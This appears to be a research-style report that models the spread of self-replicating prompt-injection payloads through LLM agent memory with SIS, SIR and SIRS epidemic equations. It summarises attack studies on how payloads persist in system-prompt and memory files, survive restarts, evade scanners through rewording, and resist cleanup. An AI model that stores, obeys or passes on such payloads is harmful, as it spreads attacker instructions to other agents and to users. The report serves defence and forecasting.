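# Choosing SIS, SIR or SIRS models for exploits that persist in agent memory

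## What do the SIS, SIR and SIRS models assume?

SIS, SIR and SIRS are three mathematical models of how an infection spreads through a population. Each name lists the states an individual passes through: S for susceptible, I for infected, R for recovered. Epidemiologists developed the models for human disease, and around 1990 computer scientists applied them to computer viruses. They now also apply to AI agents, because text can copy itself from one agent to another much as a virus spreads between machines. Infection works the same way in all three models, but they differ in what happens after recovery. Under SIS an individual can be reinfected immediately, under SIR it never can, and under SIRS it can after a period of immunity ends.

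### Agents, memory and text that copies itself

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is software that runs such a model in a loop and acts on its output, for example by sending an email, editing a file or calling another program. The model works only from the text in its context window, which has limited space. The agent keeps what it needs for later sessions in persistent memory, which consists of files, databases or stored notes. A context reset at the end of a session clears the conversation but leaves persistent memory in place. A memory wipe deletes persistent memory or restores it to an earlier state.

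An LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can treat a sentence in an email or document as a command. A self-replicating prompt is text that exploits this weakness to make an agent copy the prompt into its output, where the next agent reads it. If the prompt also makes the agent store it, the infection can outlast a context reset. Here, "payload" means text that makes an agent store it and pass it on, with or without a further harmful instruction (security papers often use the word for the harmful instruction alone). An agent is infected if it holds the payload in a form that can make the agent transmit it.

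*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated the first worm of this kind, Morris II, against email assistants that look up old messages before drafting a reply. Nassi explained in a statement, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, that a poisoned email entered one assistant's database and the replies drafted from it infected the next assistant's database.

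Later accounts differ on how long such an infection lasts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the copy in the database as a form of persistence, but notes that the experiment proved feasibility in a controlled setting and that no such worm had been observed on public email. *AgentWorm* (2026), which presents a later attack on the agent platform OpenClaw, describes the earlier worms as stateless and says that they stop once the retrieved text changes. This disagreement matters because an epidemic model requires a number for how long an infection lasts.

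### The equations

*Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a review by Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), sets out the framework these models share. The models divide a population of fixed size into compartments, where s, i and r are the shares of agents that are susceptible, infected and recovered. The shares add up to 1. "Recovered" means immune or out of the population, so an agent that someone has cleaned but not protected counts as susceptible.

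Suppose every agent has k contacts, drawn at random from the whole population. A share i of those contacts is infected, and each infected contact transmits at rate β, so a susceptible agent becomes infected at rate βk·i. If a share s of the population is susceptible, new infections occur across the population at rate βk·s·i. Infected agents recover at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. Immune agents lose their immunity at rate ω, so immunity lasts 1/ω on average.

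| Model | Change in s | Change in i | Change in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | −βk·s·i + γ·i | βk·s·i − γ·i | no such state |
| SIR | −βk·s·i | βk·s·i − γ·i | γ·i |
| SIRS | −βk·s·i + ω·r | βk·s·i − γ·i | γ·i − ω·r |

The entry for i is the same in every row. The models differ in where agents go after they recover, which affects new infections only indirectly, by changing the number of susceptible agents.

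SIRS contains SIR and SIS as limits. When ω is 0, no agent leaves the R state, which gives SIR. As ω grows without bound, agents leave R as soon as they enter it, which gives SIS. In that limit r approaches γ·i/ω, which goes to zero, while the flow back into S, ω·r, approaches γ·i. *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power–Law Networks* (He, Dhara and Mukherjee, 2026) uses the same two limits to place SIRS between SIR and SIS. A fourth model, SI, is the case γ = 0, where no agent recovers and any transmission eventually spreads the infection to every agent. SI is the natural starting point for a payload that no one has noticed.

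### What the equations take for granted

Random mixing is the strongest of the assumptions, because real contacts cluster and clustering slows an outbreak. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, found that when people shared software mostly within local groups, a virus could spread roughly linearly, whereas the random-mixing model predicts exponential growth. Exploits should spread similarly among agents that exchange messages mainly within one team or company.

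The equations above also assume that the number of contacts, k, stays the same however large the population is. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues mention an alternative in which contacts grow in proportion to the population, so each individual's risk depends on the number of infected individuals rather than their share. This alternative seems more accurate for a channel that every agent reads, where one post reaches a hundred agents in a small deployment and ten thousand in a large one.

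The models assume that each agent recovers independently of the others. In the simplest version, the probability of recovery per unit time is also constant, so an agent infected for a month is no more likely to recover tomorrow than one infected this morning. Scheduled memory wipes would violate the assumption of constant probability, and good incident response violates the assumption of independence. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) proposed a "kill signal", in which the discovery of one infected machine prompts a check of its neighbours, and suggested that this might explain why so few machines in well-protected businesses carried viruses. With such a signal, recovery is fastest where infection is densest, which a constant recovery rate γ cannot represent.

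Operators also start new agents and retire old ones, which a model with a fixed population leaves out. *Extending SIRS epidemics to allow for gradual waning of immunity* (El Khalifi and Britton, 2022) includes this turnover in the SIRS equations as a rate at which individuals die and susceptible newcomers replace them. Setting ω to 0 in these equations makes immunity permanent, but the infection can still persist because newcomers keep refilling the susceptible pool. By our calculation, the long-run infected share is then (1 − 1/R0) times the turnover rate, divided by the sum of the turnover and recovery rates, where R0 is the reproduction number derived below. So a fleet in which every cleaned agent is permanently immune may still behave like SIRS if its operators keep adding unprotected agents.

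### Why the three models begin alike

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the mean number of agents that one infected agent infects in a fully susceptible population. It follows directly from the rates. One infected agent transmits βk times per unit time and does so for a period of 1/γ on average, hence

R0 = βk/γ = λk,

where λ = β/γ measures the strength of transmission along one contact relative to recovery. The rate ω does not appear. El Khalifi and Britton give the reason: at the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so it makes no difference yet how immunity wears off.

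Early growth is the same for the same reason. With R0 in place, the shared equation for i becomes

change in i = γ·(R0·s − 1)·i.

While s is close to 1, the infected share grows exponentially at rate γ(R0 − 1) in all three models. It shrinks if R0 is below 1.

The models' predictions diverge noticeably once s has fallen far enough, and s falls faster under SIR because recovered agents do not return to S. The figures in this paragraph were calculated for this report and assume R0 = 2. When 1% of agents are infected, the growth rate has dropped from γ to 0.98γ under SIS and 0.96γ under SIR, a gap too small to detect in noisy incident reports. When 10% are infected, the rates are 0.80γ and 0.54γ. The SIR outbreak then peaks with about 15% of agents infected at once and declines, while under SIS the infected share keeps rising towards 50%. Someone who fits a model to the first few days of an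 outbreak can therefore estimate R0 reasonably well but learn almost nothing about which of the three models the outbreak will follow.

### Where each model ends up

In the SIS model, infection stops changing when new infections balance recoveries. Apart from i = 0, this requires R0·s = 1, so s = 1/R0. Everyone else is infected, and the endemic level is

i = 1 − 1/R0.

The SIRS model has the same condition on s, since its equation for i is the same. The remaining 1 − 1/R0 of the population now divides into infected and immune agents. For r to stay constant, γ·i must equal ω·r, so r = γ·i/ω. Putting this into i + r = 1 − 1/R0 gives

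i = (1 − 1/R0)·ω/(ω + γ).

The added factor, ω/(ω + γ), is the fraction of each cycle of infection and immunity that an agent spends infected. It approaches 1 as immunity becomes very short, which restores the SIS level, and 0 as immunity becomes very long.

An SIR outbreak has no endemic level above zero. The useful quantity is its final size, the share of agents that the infection reaches before it ends. Divide the equation for s by the equation for r, and the infected share cancels: s falls by R0·s for each unit that r gains. The solution is s = exp(−R0·r) if nearly everyone was susceptible at the start. At the end no one is infected, so s = 1 − r, and

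r = 1 − exp(−R0·r).

One solution is always r = 0. A second, positive solution exists only when R0 exceeds 1. The positive solution is always below 1 because some agents are still susceptible when no infected agents remain.

The table gives values for three reproduction numbers, calculated here from these formulas. The SIRS values are for the case where immunity lasts nine times as long as infection.

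| R0 | SIS: infected at any time in the long run | SIRS: infected at any time in the long run | SIR: ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 3.3% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 8% | 99% |

The last column counts something different from the other two, so it is easy to misread. An SIR forecast of 80% means that 80% of agents are infected at some point and none are infected at the end. An SIS forecast of 50% means that half of the agents are infected on any given day, as individual agents repeatedly recover and are reinfected.

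SIRS also reaches its endemic level differently. With long immunity, the first wave leaves many agents immune, so infection falls until immunity wears off and a smaller wave follows. For R0 = 2 and the immunity assumed in the table, this report calculates that later waves are about 20 average infection periods apart. In a small population, infection may fall so low after the first wave that it dies out by chance, which the smooth equations cannot show.

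Standard SIRS also assumes that an agent is fully immune until a random moment and fully susceptible after it. El Khalifi and Britton compared this with immunity that fades gradually, holding R0 and the total amount of immunity fixed. For an R0 of 5, an infectious period of seven days and immunity lasting one year on average, they report that 1.6% of the population is infected in the long run under standard SIRS (the simpler formula above gives 1.5%), about 3% if immunity declines linearly and 4.9% if it declines exponentially. Fitting standard SIRS to an observed level of 1.6% therefore gives an R0 of 5, while the gradual versions give 2.6 and 2.1 respectively. These parameters are for a disease like COVID-19, so the percentages don't carry over to agents. But a filter's protection also fades gradually if it misses a few more rewordings of a payload each month, and standard SIRS would then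 understate how much infection remains.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

The epidemic threshold is the value of λ below which an outbreak stays small or dies out quickly. In a well-mixed population, the threshold is λ = 1/k for all three models, where R0 = 1. However, the threshold doesn't separate the same outcomes in all three models. This difference becomes important on networks with hubs, where the thresholds themselves can also differ.

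In the SIR model, the infection always ends, and the threshold determines how much of the population it eventually reaches. According to He and colleagues, that share is negligible below the threshold and substantial above it.

In SIS and SIRS, the threshold concerns how long the infection survives. In any finite population these infections also end, because eventually every infected agent happens to recover before passing the infection on, and none is left to restart it. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, points out that this may happen very soon or take as long as the age of the universe. Mathematicians therefore study how survival time grows with the number of agents. It grows at most as a power of that number below the threshold, and exponentially or nearly so above it. The endemic level in the equations is a plateau that the infection holds for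 that time before dying out.

An SIS outbreak lasts far longer in a larger population. By our calculation, a well-mixed outbreak that starts with one infected agent and R0 = 2 lasts an average of about 31 infection periods among 20 agents and about 60 million among 100. If each infection lasts a day, those averages are about a month and more than 150,000 years. An SIR outbreak in either population would end within weeks.

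In all three models, an exploit can die out before causing an outbreak even above the threshold, because the first infected agent, or the few it infects, may recover before passing it on. With constant rates and a large population, the chance that a single introduction dies out early is 1/R0 (calculated for this report), so half of introductions fail at R0 = 2 and one in five at R0 = 5. One harmless incident is therefore weak evidence that a system is below the threshold.

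### The same choice for computer viruses

In 1991, IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White published one of the first epidemiological models of computer viruses, an SIS model. As Chakrabarti and colleagues summarise it, machines are points in a network, a virus crosses each link at a fixed rate, and each infected machine is cured at a fixed rate. In the notation used here, the infected share settles at 1 − γ/(βk), with k now the average number of links, and the threshold is λ = 1/k. White and colleagues later wrote that their models assume that an infected system returns to the pool of uninfected systems when someone discovers it and cleans it up. In their simulation of 100 machines, a virus that spread five times as fast as people removed it rose to a plateau, and one that spread 10% more slowly than people removed it died out.

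SIS was a reasonable choice for the early 1990s, because cleaning a hard disk did nothing to stop the next infected diskette. But the IBM group's own records contain hints that machines could also become immune. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White followed a large population of office PCs while its organisations introduced anti-virus software, user education and central reporting. The average incident shrank from 3.4 machines to 1.6, and the share of incidents involving more than five machines fell from 12% to 2.5%. They concluded that the population was below the epidemic threshold and that its susceptibility had measurably declined. A machine that has acquired a scanner able to recognise a virus has arguably moved into the R state for that virus, at least for as long as the scanner runs and the virus keeps its form. Kephart and White also noted that a clean-up could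 miss an infected diskette, which none of the three models represents, and that this diskette would later start a second round that looked like a new incident.

Researchers disagreed openly over the choice once physicists began studying networks with hubs. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani had concluded that a computer virus could spread widely even at very low levels of infection. Lloyd and May's findings differed, and eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reported Lloyd's explanation that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had used a model in which an infected computer could catch the virus again.

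## When is an agent infected, and what ends the infection?

The recovery rate γ depends on whether the infected individual is defined as a single session, an agent together with its files, or a store that several agents read. A context reset ends a session's infection, but an agent with the payload in persistent memory stays infected.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as its model parameters plus its memory, and a session as one conversation between resets. After each session, an update rule combines the old memory with the session's content to produce the new memory. An injected instruction can therefore become part of the agent's state and carry over into later sessions. Without an update rule, the agent would start every session in the same state, and the instruction would be lost at the reset.

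The choice of unit can move a forecast across the epidemic threshold. Suppose an agent's sessions last an hour, its operator wipes its memory every 30 days, and it infects one other agent per day while it carries the payload. If the payload exists only in the conversation, R0 is 1/24, or about 0.04. If it stays in memory until the wipe, R0 is 30. Someone who used the session length to set γ when the payload was in memory would forecast that a very fast outbreak dies out at once.

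Sometimes the memory store is a better unit to count than the session. *AgentWorm* also tests its attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform where all sessions on a machine share one personality file. One successful write to that file affects every session on the machine, and one deletion cleans them all. The epidemic models assume that individuals recover independently, but these sessions don't, so it makes more sense to count machines.

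An agent can hold a copy of the text without being infected. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe persistent infection as a sequence in which an agent writes attacker-influenced text to a store, a model later reads that text back into its context, and the agent then acts on it. A copy that no model reads again can't infect any agent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test in *Mind Viruses*, where a judging model inspected the files an agent left behind and counted the agent as infected only if those files would probably lead it to spread the payload in its next session. In a related experiment, they had tried judging agents by their behaviour or by questioning them afterwards, and found both methods noisy.

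### How each kind of storage loses a payload

| Where the payload is | When the model reads it again | What sets γ |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Throughout the session | How often the context resets |
| First-in-first-out memory | While the entry is still in memory | How fast new entries arrive, divided by the memory's capacity |
| Retrieval database | When a query happens to match it | How often someone deletes entries |
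| Ordinary file | When the agent opens the file | How often someone deletes or overwrites the file |
| File loaded into the system prompt | At the start of every session | How often someone, or the agent itself, cleans the file |

**If the payload exists only in the conversation**, 1/γ is the length of the session that remains after infection. Operators can also limit other payloads to one session by using OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards their file changes when the session ends. In the *AgentWorm* tests on four models, the payload reached the agent's permanent configuration in 79% of trials without the sandbox and in none with it. But none of the 82 parseable public OpenClaw configuration files in the study had the sandbox switched on.

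**First-in-first-out memory** has a fixed capacity and drops its oldest entry to make room for a new one. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind of memory, simulated agents that chat in random pairs and keep recently seen images in an album. The payload was an image. In a population of 256 agents, 44–56% were producing the harmful output after 16 rounds of chat when albums held two images, compared with 86–90% when albums held six. A longer album takes longer to push the payload out, so γ is lower.

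Infection was slightly lower with albums of ten images (78–90%) than with albums of six. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the agent retrieving the infectious image less often when the album holds more harmless ones. Increasing album capacity therefore slows recovery, but eventually also weakens transmission.

The simulation also suggests that γ may not be constant. In each round, half the agents ask questions and half answer, and only those who answer store a new image. By this report's calculation, an image therefore stays in an album of length two for about four rounds. The agent asks a question in about two of those, so R0 is about 2 if every question transmits, and the standard SIS model predicts an endemic level of 50%. In the simulation, infection passed 90% by about round 24, probably because recovery slows as infection spreads. Each new exposure adds another copy of the infected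 image to the back of the queue, so once most agents are infected, few of them see enough clean images in a row to lose the payload. A forecast that uses a γ measured early in such an outbreak would therefore underestimate infection.

Yang and colleagues found a simpler way for eviction to fail. They exposed agents with a sliding window of recent text to a poisoned web page for three rounds, then gave them 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once the window filled. A payload that made the agent keep returning to the page was still present in every round, because each visit put a new copy into the window. The memory evicted old text at the same speed in both cases, but the recovery rate γ was effectively zero for the second payload. Presumably γ would rise if someone blocked the page.

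A retrieval database keeps each entry until someone deletes it and gives the model only the entries that best match the current query. A stored payload therefore remains even if it goes unretrieved for long stretches. In a database of 3,000 entries, Yang and colleagues counted about 240 copies of a payload designed to match many different queries, and about 100 copies of ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries at a time, about 23 were copies of the payload designed to match many queries. Neither kind left the database. They differed in how many copies got in and how often the agent read them, and both differences belong in β.

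The disagreement over whether the email worm Morris II is persistent or stateless comes partly from using different units of infection. The worm is persistent in the assistant's database, where the poisoned message stays, but stateless in a drafting session, where the infection ends when the assistant retrieves different messages. A model of the worm should treat the database as infected and retrieval as part of transmission.

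Many agents summarise their experience before storing it, which filters out some payloads. Yang and colleagues report that their attack succeeded about 77% of the time when agents kept raw history, about 12% when they stored written reflections, and 3–15% when they stored refined lessons. In an epidemic model, this mostly lowers β, because the agent summarises the text once, when it enters memory. Summarising would raise γ only if the agent kept rewriting old entries.

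An **ordinary file**, such as an agent's notes or project files, stays until someone deletes or overwrites it, so γ can be very low here too. But the payload has no effect until the agent opens the file. Zha and Wang distinguish files that the system reads automatically, those that an agent reads when a user or task calls for them, and those that only local tools read. Hermes Agent uses the second arrangement for its skill packages (add-on instructions for particular jobs). It loads a short description at the start and the full text only on request. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials there, against 91% for the corresponding route on OpenClaw. *AgentWorm* attributes the lower rate partly to this on-request loading and partly to a security scanner.

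### Files that load at the start of every session

An infection lasts longest when the payload is in a file that the platform inserts into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. OpenClaw inserts the files that define an agent's personality and working rules. *AgentWorm* reports a test of how long a payload survives in one of these files. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of three infection routes and three kinds of harmful instruction, and restarted every infected agent five times. The payload was still in the file after the fifth restart in all 90 trials.

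After a restart, agents carried out the harmful instruction at a mean rate of 0.90 when the infection had come through a skill package, 0.82 through a web page and 0.78 through a direct message. The payload was there throughout, so a missed execution wasn't a recovery. But an operator who watched only behaviour could easily mistake it for a recovery, and the next execution for a reinfection, which would look like SIS. If restarts are independent, 41% of agents at the highest of these rates would miss at least one execution in five restarts, and 71% at the lowest (calculated here).

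The test supports an SI model, in which the recovery rate γ is 0. Restarting an agent doesn't end the infection, because each restart loads the file again and the agent has little reason to doubt instructions in its own configuration. The model becomes SIS, SIR or SIRS only when someone intervenes. γ is then the rate at which that person finds and cleans infected agents, so it depends more on the operator's diligence than on the payload. *AgentWorm* therefore bases the cleanup rate in its SIS forecast on an assumption about operators.

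The 90 agents went through 450 restarts without losing the infection. This is consistent with a γ of zero but also, by our calculation, with a loss rate of up to about 0.7% per restart, or an average infection lasting at least 150 restarts. That is long enough to justify using SI for the early stage of an outbreak. But five restarts per agent is a short test compared with months of ordinary use, in which an agent or its owner might rewrite the file for some other reason.

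The result also depends on the language model. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed payloads directly in the system-prompt file of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents refused to follow the payloads, removed them from the file and warned the other agent instead of infecting it. For such agents, γ is high even if no human inspects the file. In other runs, an agent with a protective warning in its instructions persuaded its infected partner to clean its own file, so contact with another agent can also lead to recovery. "Never self-corrected" therefore describes the agents in one test, and a mixed population would need a different γ for each language model.

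### The same payload in different files

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how much the choice of file affects transmission. Their "virus chain" is a simplified version of a large network in which agents meet briefly and then lose their conversation. Each agent has its own isolated computer with an empty memory file and a personality file, which the platform loads into the system prompt. Two agents connect and take ten turns each, during which they can exchange messages. The researchers then reset the context, leaving only the files, and the judging model classifies the second agent as infected or not.

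An agent that becomes infected meets new, uninfected agents in the next hop. Following every infection would require exponentially more runs, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them evenly among the infected agents. The share of meetings that end in infection estimates the probability of transmission at that hop.

The results below are for payloads that ask for a concrete action, such as creating a file. "Failed at the sender" mostly means that the infected agent never brought up the payload, and "failed at the target" mostly means that the other agent refused.

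| Where the sender held the payload | Share of infections | Transmitted | Failed at the sender | Failed at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt file, first agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| System-prompt file, later agents | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from how often agents tried to pass the payload on. Agents with the payload in the system prompt tried in 77% of meetings, and agents with it elsewhere tried in about 32%. When they tried, the first group succeeded about 71% of the time and the second a little over half the time (both calculated here from the table). Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that agents which start a session without the payload in their system prompt often overlook or dismiss the instructions to spread it. The first agent almost always tried, since its personality file contained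 only the payload. Later agents also had default instructions, and sometimes unfinished tasks that distracted them.

To reach the epidemic threshold, an infected agent needs to meet about two others before it recovers if the payload is in the system prompt, and about six if it is in another file (again calculated here). The same payload could therefore spread in one deployment and die out in another with the same cleaning schedule.

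The agents chose the file themselves, so it may not be the whole cause. An agent that only partly accepted a payload might have put it somewhere less prominent and also rewritten it in weaker terms. An experiment that placed identical text in both locations would isolate the effect of the file.

Across three agent platforms, Zha and Wang found higher compliance with payloads in scheduled task files, which enter the model's context as if a user had sent them, than with payloads in system-prompt files. They describe compliance only as "high" and "lower", without giving rates. This is compatible with the virus-chain finding, because the platforms read both of these locations automatically, whereas the weak location in the virus chain was a file that the agent had to choose to open. Automatic reading probably matters most for β, followed by the exact position in the prompt.

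### Carriers without symptoms, and symptoms without spread

An agent can transmit a payload without carrying out its harmful instruction. *AgentWorm* calls such agents "asymptomatic carriers". With the model Kimi-K2.5, the payload reached the configuration file in 65% of trials and the agent passed it on in 55%, but it executed the harmful instruction in 48%. When the researchers restricted which commands agents could run, execution across four models fell from 71% to zero, while persistence fell only from 79% to 75% and propagation from 76% to 70%.

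*AgentWorm* defines infection as persistence, execution and propagation together. By that definition the restriction cured every agent, even though the payload was spreading almost as before. An epidemic model should count any agent that can transmit the payload as infected, and track harm separately. Gu and colleagues do this in their equations, with one variable for the share of agents that carry the image and another for the probability that a carrier shows symptoms. In several of their failed attacks, the image still passed readily from album to album, but the agents carrying it mostly failed to produce the exact harmful output, so counting symptoms would have made the outbreak appear to fade.

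An agent can also carry an attack without spreading it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants have private memories and no contact with each other, and infection passes only through documents that their users exchange. For the infection to keep spreading, an assistant has to remember both the attacker's goal and the instruction to pass it on. Some assistants kept the goal but dropped the instruction. Such an agent is a dead-end host, meaning that it may harm its user but infects no one. It counts as a victim but can be treated as uninfected when modeling transmission.

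Outside the laboratory, infected agents often seem to infect no others. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found roughly 2,000 that tried to make readers spread something. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied and reposted, but they soon stopped after the seven did. There was no sign that their reposts led other agents to repost. The number of reposts therefore reflected how often the seven accounts posted and gave no evidence of an R0 above 1, even though a chart of posts would have looked like an epidemic.

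### Payloads that change as they spread

Agents often retell a payload in their own words, and its meaning may change after enough retellings. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with payloads that promote an ideology, over chains of up to ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on, whatever the content, and separately questioned it to see whether it held the original view. With some payloads, the view faded while the infection rate stayed the same, so what the agents kept was mainly the urge to pass the message on. One argument for AI rights became a general promise to acknowledge and remember other agents, and a claim about American dominance became concern for the computers the agents ran on.

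They describe two causes. The payload merges with the default instructions in the target's personality file, and each retelling shifts the message towards something the agents find easier to accept.

An agent with such a faded payload counts as infected for forecasting spread, because it still transmits, but it may not matter for forecasting harm. Using one count for both forecasts is risky. A scanner that searches for the original wording would report falling infection and suggest a substantial recovery rate γ, even though no agent has recovered.

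Changes in wording can raise or lower β, depending on how the payload travels. *AgentWorm* compares three routes over chains of up to five hops. When agents passed on a skill package or a link to a web page, the content stayed identical, and 96% and 86% of attempts at each further hop succeeded, respectively. When they had to write the payload out in a message, its instructions became vaguer and less authoritative, and success per hop was 74%. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes the same decay when assistants reproduce a payload from memory. When an outside service restored a clean copy at each hop, infection reached 60–80% of agents in the larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops.

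Selection can work against decay, since versions that spread better leave more copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran four action payloads for 20 hops. All four survived, two with text close to the original and two with accumulated changes. The researchers then compared surviving versions with the originals in 50 single-hop trials each, and some of the changed versions spread better. The set-up was artificial because, between hops, they deleted every file except the one holding the payload. Still, a β measured on the first hop may be too high for a payload that agents retell loosely, and too low for one that has been circulating for a while.

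### When the model needs a latent state

Epidemiologists add a latent state, usually written E for "exposed", for individuals who have caught an infection but can't transmit it yet. Many payloads in agent memory are inactive at any given moment, but modeling them often doesn't require an E state. If an agent retrieves a stored payload in about one session in 50, however long ago it stored it, dividing β by 50 accounts for the weaker transmission. If the payload also takes 50 times as long to remove, R0 is unchanged but the outbreak grows 50 times more slowly (a calculation made here), which makes such payloads easy to underestimate.

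A model needs a latent state when newly infected agents are less able to transmit than agents infected some time ago. Suppose a platform reads its task file once a day. An agent that stores a payload there just after the daily reading can't act on it for nearly 24 hours. Document workflows can also cause a delay, as when an assistant reads a report on Monday and its user doesn't ask for a new document until Friday. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, every infection passes through such a gap between a reading task and a writing task. A low contact rate describes the gap well enough if writing tasks come at random, but if they follow reading after a typical delay, the model should include that delay.

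Leaving it out biases the estimate of R0 from early growth. Let latent agents become infectious at rate σ, and suppose that operators clean only infectious agents. Early infections then grow at the rate g that solves

(g + σ)(g + γ) = σ·βk.

With R0 = 2 and a latent period as long as the infectious period, the growth rate g is 0.41γ. Without the latent state it would be γ. Fitting a model with no latent state to the slower growth would give R0 = 1.41 (all calculated here).

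Cleaning can affect latent agents too, and this changes R0 itself. A latent agent already holds the payload in its files, so a routine memory wipe removes it just as well as from an infectious agent. If wipes reach both at rate γ, only a fraction σ/(σ + γ) of infected agents ever become infectious, and

R0 = (βk/γ)·σ/(σ + γ).

In the example above, R0 falls from 2 to 1, which is the threshold. The drop applies only to wipes that don't depend on anyone noticing the infection. If operators clean agents after they see harmful behaviour or suspicious messages, they miss latent agents, and R0 stays at 2.

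## Can a cleaned agent be infected again?

A memory wipe ends an infection only if it removes every copy of the payload that the agent would read again. Even a complete wipe usually leaves the agent as easy to infect as it was before.

### What a wipe changes

Suppose an operator finds the payload in an agent's memory file and deletes that file, but leaves the personality file, the scheduled task file and any retrieval database unchanged. The operator then replaces the deleted file with the platform's default or a backup. A backup is clean only if it predates the infection, so if nobody noticed the payload for a month and the operator keeps two weeks of backups, every backup may contain it. When the agent restarts, it reads its files, its scheduled tasks and whatever is waiting in its inbox or shared folders, which may still include the message that infected it.

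If the wipe removes every copy, the agent still has the same language model, default instructions, permissions and contacts as before. Unlike a person who recovers from measles, it gains no immunity, so it should respond to the payload much as it did the first time. The wipe has moved it from I to S, which makes SIS the right model. SIR or SIRS would apply only if the agent also gained some protection, such as a new filter or a lasting warning.

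Cleaning often falls short of this. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious memories in agents during ordinary tasks, then gave each affected agent a neutral clean-up request that didn't identify the bad entry. Across 24 combinations of agent platform, memory system and language model, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of cases on average. These memories were not self-replicating, but an agent cleaning up a self-replicating payload would also have to find it among its own notes.

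Deletion works better when someone already knows which entry to delete. *MemPoison* (2026) removed the known bad entry from the store and let the agent search its memory again. More than 90% of the previously poisoned responses were then clean.

Some payloads are hard to remove even once found. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory, reports a test of seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 malicious entries. Procedures were scored on how well they removed bad entries, kept good ones and stopped the bad ones from re-emerging. Doing nothing or deleting everything scored zero. The best procedure, which deleted whatever came from an untrusted source, scored 0.64, while scanning the content for signs of attack scored 0.036. No automatic procedure could remove an instruction embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source without also destroying that memory.

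### Three routes back

A clean agent can catch the payload from another agent or from a reservoir, and an agent that only appears clean can relapse. The table adds each route to the SIS model from the first section.

| Route back | Change in i | Additional equation | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent | βk·s·i − γ·i | none | λk |
| Reservoir | βk·s·i + b·s·w − γ·i | change in w = ξ·(i − w) | λk + b/γ |
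| Relapse | βk·s·i − γ·i + ρ·h | change in h = p·γ·i − ρ·h | λk/(1 − p) |

**Another agent** needs no new term, because the SIS model already covers reinfection by contact.

The reservoir equations come from models of cholera and similar diseases. *Multiple Transmission Pathways and Disease Dynamics in a Waterborne Pathogen Model* (Tien and Earn, 2010) extends SIR with a compartment for contaminated water. Infected people shed the pathogen into the water, other people catch it by drinking, and the pathogen decays at rate ξ. The version in the table returns cleaned agents to S. In that version, w is the level of contamination in the shared documents, scaled so that it equals i at equilibrium, and b is the rate of infection through documents.

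The decay rate ξ is missing from R0 only because b already includes it. If documents stay in use twice as long, b doubles. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to reproduction numbers, explains that a model of direct transmission works well enough when the environment changes quickly, but may fail when the pathogen persists there.

Tien and Earn show that if the length of an infection is known, fitting a model without a reservoir to early growth gives too low an R0. For example, if a payload with R0 = 2 spreads equally through messages and documents, and contamination lasts ten times as long as an infection, the outbreak grows at 0.27γ, where γ is the recovery rate. Fitting a model without a reservoir to that growth would give an R0 of 1.27 (calculated here). An operator who trusted that estimate would expect to stop the outbreak by cutting transmission by about a fifth, but it would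 take a cut of half.

Some reservoirs, such as an attacker's web page, stay poisoned however many agents the operator cleans. Suppose each clean agent catches the payload from the page at a constant rate c, the operator cleans infected agents at rate γ, and agents never infect each other. The infected share then settles at c/(c + γ). If a clean agent is infected after 10 days on average and an infected agent is cleaned after 30, that share is 75% (calculated here). There is no epidemic threshold, so cleaning agents faster lowers the infected share but never brings it to zero. Blocking the page would let cleaning remove the remaining infections.

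**Relapse** is reinfection from a copy of the exploit that the agent still holds. In the table, h is the share of agents that have stopped transmitting but still hold a copy, p is the probability that a cleaned agent is one of them, and ρ is the rate at which they relapse. Epidemiologists often model relapse with SIRI, which has a direct return from R to I. According to *Analysis of a SIRI epidemic model with distributed delay and relapse* (2018), SIRI suits diseases that return after incomplete treatment or when a latent infection reactivates.

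A hidden copy of the payload could remain in several places in an agent's memory. An operator can undo deletions made by the recovery tool in *memorywire*, so a careless restore could bring the payload back. A background task in the same system also copies selected short-term memories into long-term storage, by default every 60 seconds. If someone cleaned only the long-term store, this task could copy the payload back into it.

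*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, provides a way to measure the problem. It groups sessions in which an agent retrieves poisoned content by whether the agent retrieved only the original entries, only other entries that carry the payload, or both. Deleting the originals wouldn't have protected the agent in sessions where it retrieved only the others.

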